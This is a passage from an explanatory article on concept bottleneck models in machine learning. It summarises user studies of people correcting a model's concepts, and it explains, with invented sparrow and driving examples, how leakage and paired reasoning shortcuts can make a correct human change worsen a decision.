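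*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports that on BDD-OIA, the average gap between the system's confidence in its concepts and their accuracy fell from 84 to 58 percentage points. The concept score rose from 34 to 42, while the action score fell from 72 to 70. The system was still badly overconfident, and it required training several networks instead of one. People labelling concepts can also start with those in which the system has the least confidence. The tests did not address whether drivers or supervisors would heed warnings of low confidence.

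### Correcting one concept at a time

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, are designed to let people correct concepts. A network, usually trained on concept labels, predicts the concepts, and a second part makes the final prediction from the concepts alone. The second part is normally a learned weighted sum rather than a hand-written rule.

Suppose a model distinguishes two species of sparrow with this invented formula:

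score = 3 × striped chest − 2 × warm-coloured eyebrow

A positive score means a Savannah sparrow, and a negative score means a Le Conte's sparrow. The network fails to detect the stripes (0) but detects the eyebrow (1), so the score is −2 and the model predicts "Le Conte's". If a person sees the stripes and changes the 0 to 1, the score becomes 1 and the prediction changes to "Savannah". This corrects a single decision, whereas editing the Overcooked teammate's tree changed how it behaved from then on.

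Koh and colleagues showed that models became more accurate when a computer replaced wrong concept values with the correct ones from the dataset. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) point out that no person made those corrections.

Much of the evidence still comes from simulations. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the concepts are phrases in a caption that describes the image. In what the paper calls human intervention, software added one phrase typical of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, but the test included only images from the 20 classes that the model confused most often. The software also needed the correct answer to choose the phrase, and a person who already knew that answer would not need the model.

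Real people are sometimes unsure. If someone can't see the sparrow's chest clearly and sets "striped chest" to 0.6, the score is 3 × 0.6 − 2 = −0.2 and the model still gives the wrong answer. Collins and Raman (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, studied corrections like this with two datasets. One used handwritten digits with simulated uncertainty, and in the other, people labelled bird features and recorded how sure they were. Existing models had trouble with uncertain corrections, and training them on uncertain labels seemed to help.

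### When people made the corrections

Furby and colleagues ran two experiments in which people worked with concept bottleneck models. In the first, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin growths with the help of a model that diagnosed 70 per cent of them correctly. They could move a slider for each of 22 concepts, such as "plaque" or "scale", and see whether the model's diagnosis changed. Seven participants used the sliders and made 93 changes, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Those who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6 per cent of images correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who didn't.

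On images where the experts had changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent on the other images. The researchers conclude that the sliders helped experts calibrate their trust, because 66 per cent is closer to the model's accuracy of 70 per cent. But experts may have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the diagnosis. An expert can also agree with the model 70 per cent of the time while rejecting many of its correct answers.

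In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from an accurate or a less accurate model. Seeing the concepts improved their choice of moves compared with seeing only the advice (p = .042, one-tailed). Being able to change the concepts brought no clear further gain. In the groups without heatmaps, players with the less accurate model chose the best move 84.3 per cent of the time if they used the sliders and 75.7 per cent if they didn't. Across both models, the difference between slider users and non-users was not significant (p = .195).

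People's changes often made the concepts more accurate but not the model's final prediction. People also made many changes to see how the model would respond. In Blackjack, the researchers classified 160 of the 243 changes as exploration and 83 as corrections. A simulation that replaces every wrong value with the right one leaves out this behaviour.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 705 people in two experiments. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, and the AI was right on eight. Participants worked without the AI, saw only its answer, saw its answer with six concepts, or saw the same display and could change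 the concepts.

| Correct decisions | No AI | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts people could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

The three groups with AI did not differ significantly in either experiment. All three beat the group without AI on emails, but only the two groups that saw concepts did so on sparrows. Teams with concepts also averaged slightly above the AI's own 80 per cent, although the researchers don't report a test of that difference.

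Concepts helped people resist some wrong advice. When the AI was wrong about an email, people who saw only its answer were right 55 per cent of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time (p = .047). On the sparrow task, concepts did not significantly reduce overreliance on the AI.

People mostly changed concepts that the AI had got wrong. With sparrows, they changed 33 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the concepts it had got right. With emails, where concepts such as time pressure are harder to judge, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. Most of the AI's mistaken concepts went uncorrected in both experiments.

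Decisions about sparrows were more accurate when people had changed a concept (88 per cent) than when they hadn't (79 per cent, p < .001), but decisions about emails were not. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the sparrow group's accuracy to 86 per cent, significantly above that of the group that saw only the answer (p = .049).

This last comparison is not a fair test of correction, because the people who used the feature may have been more careful from the start. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, since excluding the same kind of participant made no difference with emails. But careful people may have an advantage only when they can see the evidence, such as a striped chest, and the researchers had chosen bird photographs that showed every concept clearly.

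Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups overall. People who changed concepts reported lower trust than the answer-only group on one of the eight questions, about whether the system could do better than a novice. Seeing an AI get simple features wrong may make it look less competent.

Neither pair of experiments tested whether people would notice that a name consistently meant something else. In both, the researchers had trained the models on labelled concepts, which makes shortcuts less likely.

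Real corrections have produced clearer gains in a different kind of task, document recommendation. Furby and colleagues cite a system in which people edited the concepts describing their interests, and recommendations became 20 to 47 per cent more accurate. People know their own interests better than a model does, but they don't always know more than a model about skin growths or sparrows.

### When a correct change makes the decision worse

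Concept scores can carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a driving model's training images include fallen trees, but its only concepts are "red light" and "pedestrian". The network gives a tree a pedestrian score of 0.3, and the second part of the model learns to stop whenever that score is above 0.2. The display treats anything below 0.5 as "no pedestrian". If a passenger changes the score from 0.3 to 0, the score is exactly right, but the model loses its only information about the tree and the car doesn't stop.

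*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the same reason that correcting a leaky model can reduce its accuracy. It measures leakage by how far the model outperforms the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 90 per cent accuracy and the model reaches 94, the extra four points must come from other information. A model below that limit could still be leaking, since errors in its concepts may offset the gain.

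Restricting each concept to yes or no removes the range between 0 and 0.5 where the tree was hidden. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), this reduces leakage but doesn't stop it. For instance, the network could switch on a concept irrelevant to the scene and use it as a signal.

Corrections can also backfire when the network and the second part of the model have both learned something wrong. Suppose an ambulance's network swaps red lights and pedestrians. The second part, trained on those swapped reports, will learn to stop in an emergency when the report is "red light", which really means a pedestrian. The two errors cancel out until somebody corrects the report to "pedestrian", which makes the ambulance go. With a fixed, correct rule, the same correction would have made it stop. Marconato and colleagues call such paired errors joint reasoning shortcuts, and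 report that concept labels can fix the concepts without always recovering the right rule.

A short list of concepts rarely covers everything a decision needs, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that it is unclear in what sense leakage then makes a model less interpretable. One of its test models had 500 unnamed values alongside 22 for named concepts. The paper reports that experts can still correct leaky models if the models were trained to handle corrections. In the example of the tree, a separate unnamed value could keep the car stationary after the passenger's correction. The correction would then be safe, but the display would show neither a red light nor a pedestrian, so the passenger would have no explanation for the stop.
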